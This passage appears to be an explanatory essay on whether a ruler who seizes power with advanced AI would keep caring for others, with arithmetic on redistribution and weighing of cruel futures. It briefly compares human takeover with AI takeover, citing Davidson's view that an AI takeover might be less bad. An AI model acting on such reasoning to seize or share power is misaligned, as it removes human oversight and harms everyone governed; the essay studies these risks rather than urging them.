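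Some critics doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all, since he could use AI to cure his diseases and make himself more intelligent without asking whether he wanted the right things. Habryka answered that Putin understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to improve himself, so he would have to make an effort to stay the same. That is a good reason to expect Putin to become more intelligent, but it gives much less support for expecting him to become kinder.

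The order in which a ruler gains knowledge and control over his own mind could matter too. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* imagines Adolf Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If the knowledge came first, he might realise that Jews had not caused the problems he blamed on them, and give up his antisemitism. But if he gained control first, he might fear becoming less of a Nazi and make his beliefs permanent before learning that they were false. A commenter thought that few people would lock in their values, and that a ruler would surely ask his AI for advice first. But a religious ruler might lock in his beliefs because he was afraid of losing his faith.

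### The kind of person who would take over

In a Forethought note comparing human and AI takeover, Tom Davidson argues that people willing to seize power are probably worse than average.

This selection could be strong. Suppose the public averages 50 on the invented scale of care for others, with a standard deviation of 10, and only people who score below 35 would seize power if they could. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of people would do it, and their average score would be about 31. The ruler would probably score far below the public average even if power never changed him.

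Davidson thinks a sharp cut-off like this is too simple. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on their ultimate goals than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. A general could overthrow a government because he believed that only he could save the country. An AI-enabled takeover might also require more technical understanding and less skill at dominating people than past coups did, so it could attract a different kind of person.

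Forethought accepts that even a bad person might behave better once in full control, but sadism and revenge can remain attractive even when they serve no further purpose. Davidson thinks AI is less likely than a human to have these motives. This is one reason he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, though he describes his note on the subject as rough.

### How much a small share could buy

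A very rich ruler could make other people rich while caring very little about them. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a half-joking blog post, considers a future in which a few oligarchs own nearly everything. It notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and suggests that the worst case for everybody else is owning a moon in one of his galaxies.

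Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if total wealth grew 100-fold, redistributing 1 percent of it would keep other people as well off as they are now. If it grew a million-fold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans currently redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

Suppose a ruler controls a million times today's wealth and shares 1 percent of it equally among everyone else. The population stays the same, and people have nothing except what he gives them.

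| What happens to the ruler's care | Share he spends on others | What each person has, compared with today's average |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1% | 10,000 times as much |
| It halves | 0.5% | 5,000 times as much |
| It falls to a ten-thousandth | 0.0001% | The same |
| It vanishes | 0% | Nothing |
| It turns into cruelty | 1%, spent on hurting them | Nothing, and a ruler with vast resources for making them suffer |

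The ruler could halve people's share 13 times before they had only slightly more than today's average. If his care halved every 20 years, this would take 260 years. But this margin depends on enormous growth. If wealth grew only 100-fold, his original 1 percent would leave people as well off as they are today, and the first halving would leave them half as rich.

The average can also hide who benefits. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* expected Putin to care at least slightly about ethnic Russians, which might be enough to make them fantastically rich. The commenter wouldn't say the same of all leaders. If the ruler in the example gave his whole 1 percent to a nation with 2 percent of the world's people, each person in that nation would have 500,000 times today's average. Everyone else would have nothing, although the world average would still be 10,000 times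 today's.

Being rich by today's standards may not be enough, either. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* responds to a future in which even people with much less than others own a galaxy. It argues that if resources determine how long people can stay alive, those people might die about 1,000 times sooner than the richest because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived. They would still live for an extremely long time. A ruler who came to care half as much about people could therefore greatly shorten their lives without making anyone poor in the ordinary sense.

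### Shrinking, vanishing and reversing

Most of the evidence that power makes people worse shows them caring less about others or acting more selfishly. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' payment game took more from their followers as they gained power, but that doesn't mean they stopped caring about them altogether. If a ruler changed in a similar way, vast wealth could make up for much of the lost care.

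If a ruler stopped caring about people at all, his wealth wouldn't help them. He could let them starve without hating them, once machines had replaced them at work and he had taken their land. If he left them enough land and tools, they could work for one another much as people do now, but their lives would depend on whether he ever wanted what they had. Habryka expects that a ruler who was completely indifferent to some kind of being would not create more of them, but that doesn't protect those who already exist.

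Contempt may be more dangerous than indifference, because a contemptuous ruler might not leave people alone. He could feed them lavishly and still decide whom they married, where they lived and what they said. Being 10,000 times richer than today wouldn't help someone who was never allowed to leave home. The closest experimental evidence is Kipnis's finding that managers with formal powers thought less of their workers, though as far as anyone knows, those managers didn't want to harm them.

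If a ruler's care for people turned into cruelty, greater wealth would let him do more harm. An ordinary tyrant has a limited number of prisons and guards, but a ruler with machines could torment as many people as he liked for as long as he could keep them alive. The historical evidence for cruelty as an end in itself comes mostly from individual cases, such as the serf owner Darya Saltykova, and it isn't clear that power made her cruel.

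Even a small chance of such a ruler can matter a lot. Suppose an empty future is worth 0, a future under a caring ruler is worth 1, and there is a 10 percent chance that the ruler will be cruel instead. The gamble is better than an empty future only if the cruel future is less than 9 times as bad as the caring one is good (0.9 ÷ 0.1). The limit rises to about 32 times if the chance is 3 percent, which is Habryka's guess at the chance that Putin actively wants suffering, and to 99 times if it is 1 percent.

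People disagree greatly about how bad the cruel future would be. Habryka argues that even a ruler who tortured thousands of enemies forever could do more good than harm if trillions of other people flourished, and that the ruler would have to keep creating new victims for the harm to outweigh the good. One of Habryka's critics would prefer no future to a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. Ruthenis thinks Putin with advanced AI would be worse, on average, than human extinction.
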